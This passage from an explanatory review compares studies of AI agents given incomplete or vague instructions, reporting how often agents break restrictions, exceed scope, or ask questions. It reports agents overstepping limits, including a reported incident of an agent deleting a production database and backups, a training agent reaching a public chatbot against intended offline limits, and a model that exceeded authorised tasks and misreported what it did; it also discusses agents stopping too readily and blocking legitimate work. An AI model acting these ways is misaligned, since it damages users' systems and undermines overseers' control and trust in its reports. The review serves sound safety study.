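| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

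When the constraints were missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full information, but every run that completed the task also broke a restriction. A benchmark that measured only completion would have ranked this version as the easiest of the seven. When the goal was missing, 80% of runs were compliant but unfinished. Some of those agents had sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted, which the same benchmark would count as a failure.

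The compliance rate of 4.7% probably overstates the effect of leaving a rule out. In the meeting task, the full version forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation files, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private information. The version with missing constraints removes the prohibition and the warnings, but it also tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that seems useful, so an agent that opened the files was doing what the instruction suggested. A fairer test of omission would have removed the rule without adding that instruction.

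Agents asked a question in only 4.9% of the runs with missing constraints, compared with 31.8% when the goal was missing. This makes sense because an agent that hasn't been told about a constraint can carry on, while one without a goal is stuck. Zhang and colleagues' robot starts with a list of unknown features to ask about. A software agent usually has no such list, so it must first detect that something is missing.

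Nobody answered the agents' questions during the experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version. When constraints were missing, this raised compliance from 4.7% to 9.4%. The estimated success rate was 64.8% for runs in which an agent asked, so the overall gain was small mainly because agents rarely asked. The estimate is also generous, because the researchers assumed that the user would supply everything missing and disregarded any violation the agent committed before asking.

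The harness strongly affected how often agents asked. Across the six incomplete versions, the larger of two DeepSeek models asked in 47.3% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 3.0% with one called OpenClaw. Ji and colleagues saw a smaller difference, with Codex-5.1-mini asking three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode. They suspect that Codex makes it easier to ask the user a question, but didn't test this separately.

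### Limits nobody stated and limits an agent ignored

Crossing a boundary that the user never stated is a failure of specification, and adding the boundary to the instruction fixes it. This doesn't help when the agent crosses a boundary that the user did state, because the instruction was already adequate and the fault is in the agent or its controls. Both kinds of violation can do the same damage.

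In AM-Bench, agents broke restrictions in only 1.3% of runs with full information, so nearly all the violations in the versions with incomplete constraints came from what those versions left out, made vague or encouraged. But in Ji and colleagues' study, the agent acted on a wrong object in 9.6% of the runs in which it acted, even when the instruction identified the target uniquely, and a missing name can't explain those errors. It exceeded the scope in 31.4% of those runs. These cases are harder to classify because an instruction can name a branch without specifying which command to use, and some of the instructions were vague about the action.

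Real incidents can be just as hard to sort. Ji and colleagues describe one from 2026 at PocketOS, which provided a system that car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working on the staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it deleted the company's production database and backups. Ji and colleagues attribute this to an instruction that didn't enforce the intended scope. But the same instruction would have been much less dangerous if the agent hadn't also had access to the production database.

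On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of problems with authorised scope, meaning the actions a user has permitted (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and it sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

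It is unclear how many of these cases involved a limit that somebody had stated. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as worse at staying within limits set by users, which suggests that some users had set them. But both that article and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* report that the model carried on without asking for permission, which could happen when nobody had said whether the next step was allowed. Both articles draw on the same *Wall Street Journal* report and give no violation rates, so they don't show how much of the problem came from limits nobody had stated.

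Mint also mentions an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model, running as an agent in training, reached a public chatbot although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. OpenAI already knew about this limit and had tried to enforce it, so the failure was in enforcement.

### What the remedies cost

Questions interrupt the user, and asking too many may make them ineffective. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. That is about 13 approvals for every refusal, and a user who has just approved 13 harmless requests may not read the next one carefully. Zhang and colleagues' methods reduce the number of questions, but they assume that the user understands each one and answers correctly. The agent also has to ask before it takes the action that depends on the answer, such as deleting a branch.

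Users can avoid some questions by giving explicit permissions. Naming the exact target takes only a few words, and in Ji and colleagues' tests it made the largest difference. Writing a complete list of permissions takes much more work. Huang and colleagues recommend that users state which data an agent may access, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval. Permissions can also depend on each other. In Zhang and colleagues' example, interior doors may stay open as long as the exterior doors are closed.

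Their 2018 paper suggests some ways to shorten the list. If all the boxes have the same status, the robot needs to ask about only one. The robot may also be allowed to open a door as long as it closes it before finishing. Closing the door takes only one extra step, so asking about the carpet is more useful than asking whether the door can stay open. This second approach works only for changes that the robot can undo, which excludes letting the cat out or deleting a database that has no backup.

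The developer's specification can require a model to stay within the agreed scope, but it can't identify which branch a particular user wants to delete. Ji and colleagues therefore also propose a check outside the model, where the operating system blocks certain high-risk commands or requires confirmation whatever the agent decides. This could stop both an agent that ignores a stated limit and one that was never told about it. However, somebody has to decide which commands are high-risk, which is hard because the same deletion command can be routine in one folder and disastrous in another.

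Confirmation is probably most worthwhile on systems where one change affects many others. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents exceeded the scope in 59.8% of runs on tasks that controlled deployments and traffic, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% on tasks that changed a single object, such as a branch or a file. Limiting confirmation to shared systems would reduce the number of prompts users see, but it would also let through the violations on single objects.

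Agents can also stop whenever they are unsure, but this blocks legitimate work. OpenAI faced this trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends, the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

Ji and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of when caution is worthwhile. Suppose a safe success scores 1 point and a violation loses v points. Over 100 runs, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 scores 21.4 − 27.0v, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 scores 36.8 − 46.3v. Both totals are close to zero when v is 0.8. If v is lower, DeepSeek scores more because it acts more readily. If v is higher, it loses more, and the user would be better off running neither agent on instructions this vague. This estimate leaves out the value of asking questions, which Haiku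 did in 44.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 1.7%. But the harm from deleting the wrong database far outweighs the benefit of removing an old branch, so for tasks with that kind of risk even a long series of questions would be worth asking.
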